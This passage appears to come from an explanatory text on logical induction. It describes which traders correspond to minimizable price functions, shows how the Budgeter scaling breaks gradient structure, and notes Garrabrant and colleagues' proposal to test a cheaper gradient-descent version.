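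Several traders from earlier sections fit this description. The simple trader who orders q − p shares has the function (p − q)² ÷ 2. The sum of the optimist's and pessimist's functions is lowest at 0.65, their linear pool. The trader that keeps the prices of X and not-X consistent has the function s(1 − p − r)² ÷ 2. On a single sentence, any trader whose order falls steadily as the price rises qualifies, including Kelly bettors and traders with exponential utility. The trader who orders 4(p − 0.5) shares doesn't qualify, because it buys more as the price rises and its function is shaped like a hill. That trader is why one market in the section on setting prices had three fixed points.

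The easy class includes the traders whose prices match the linear and logarithmic pools, but restricting LIA to it would take more than leaving out some traders, because Budgeter multiplies a trader's whole order by a factor that depends on all the prices involved. When the order covers several sentences, the scaled order is usually not the gradient of any function, even if the original was.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose testing, on a limited domain, a version of logical induction that needs less computation. Its traders would run in constant or linear time, and it would find approximate prices by gradient descent, a method that minimizes a function in small steps. They describe whether such a program would learn to respect logical patterns as an empirical question that nobody had yet tested.
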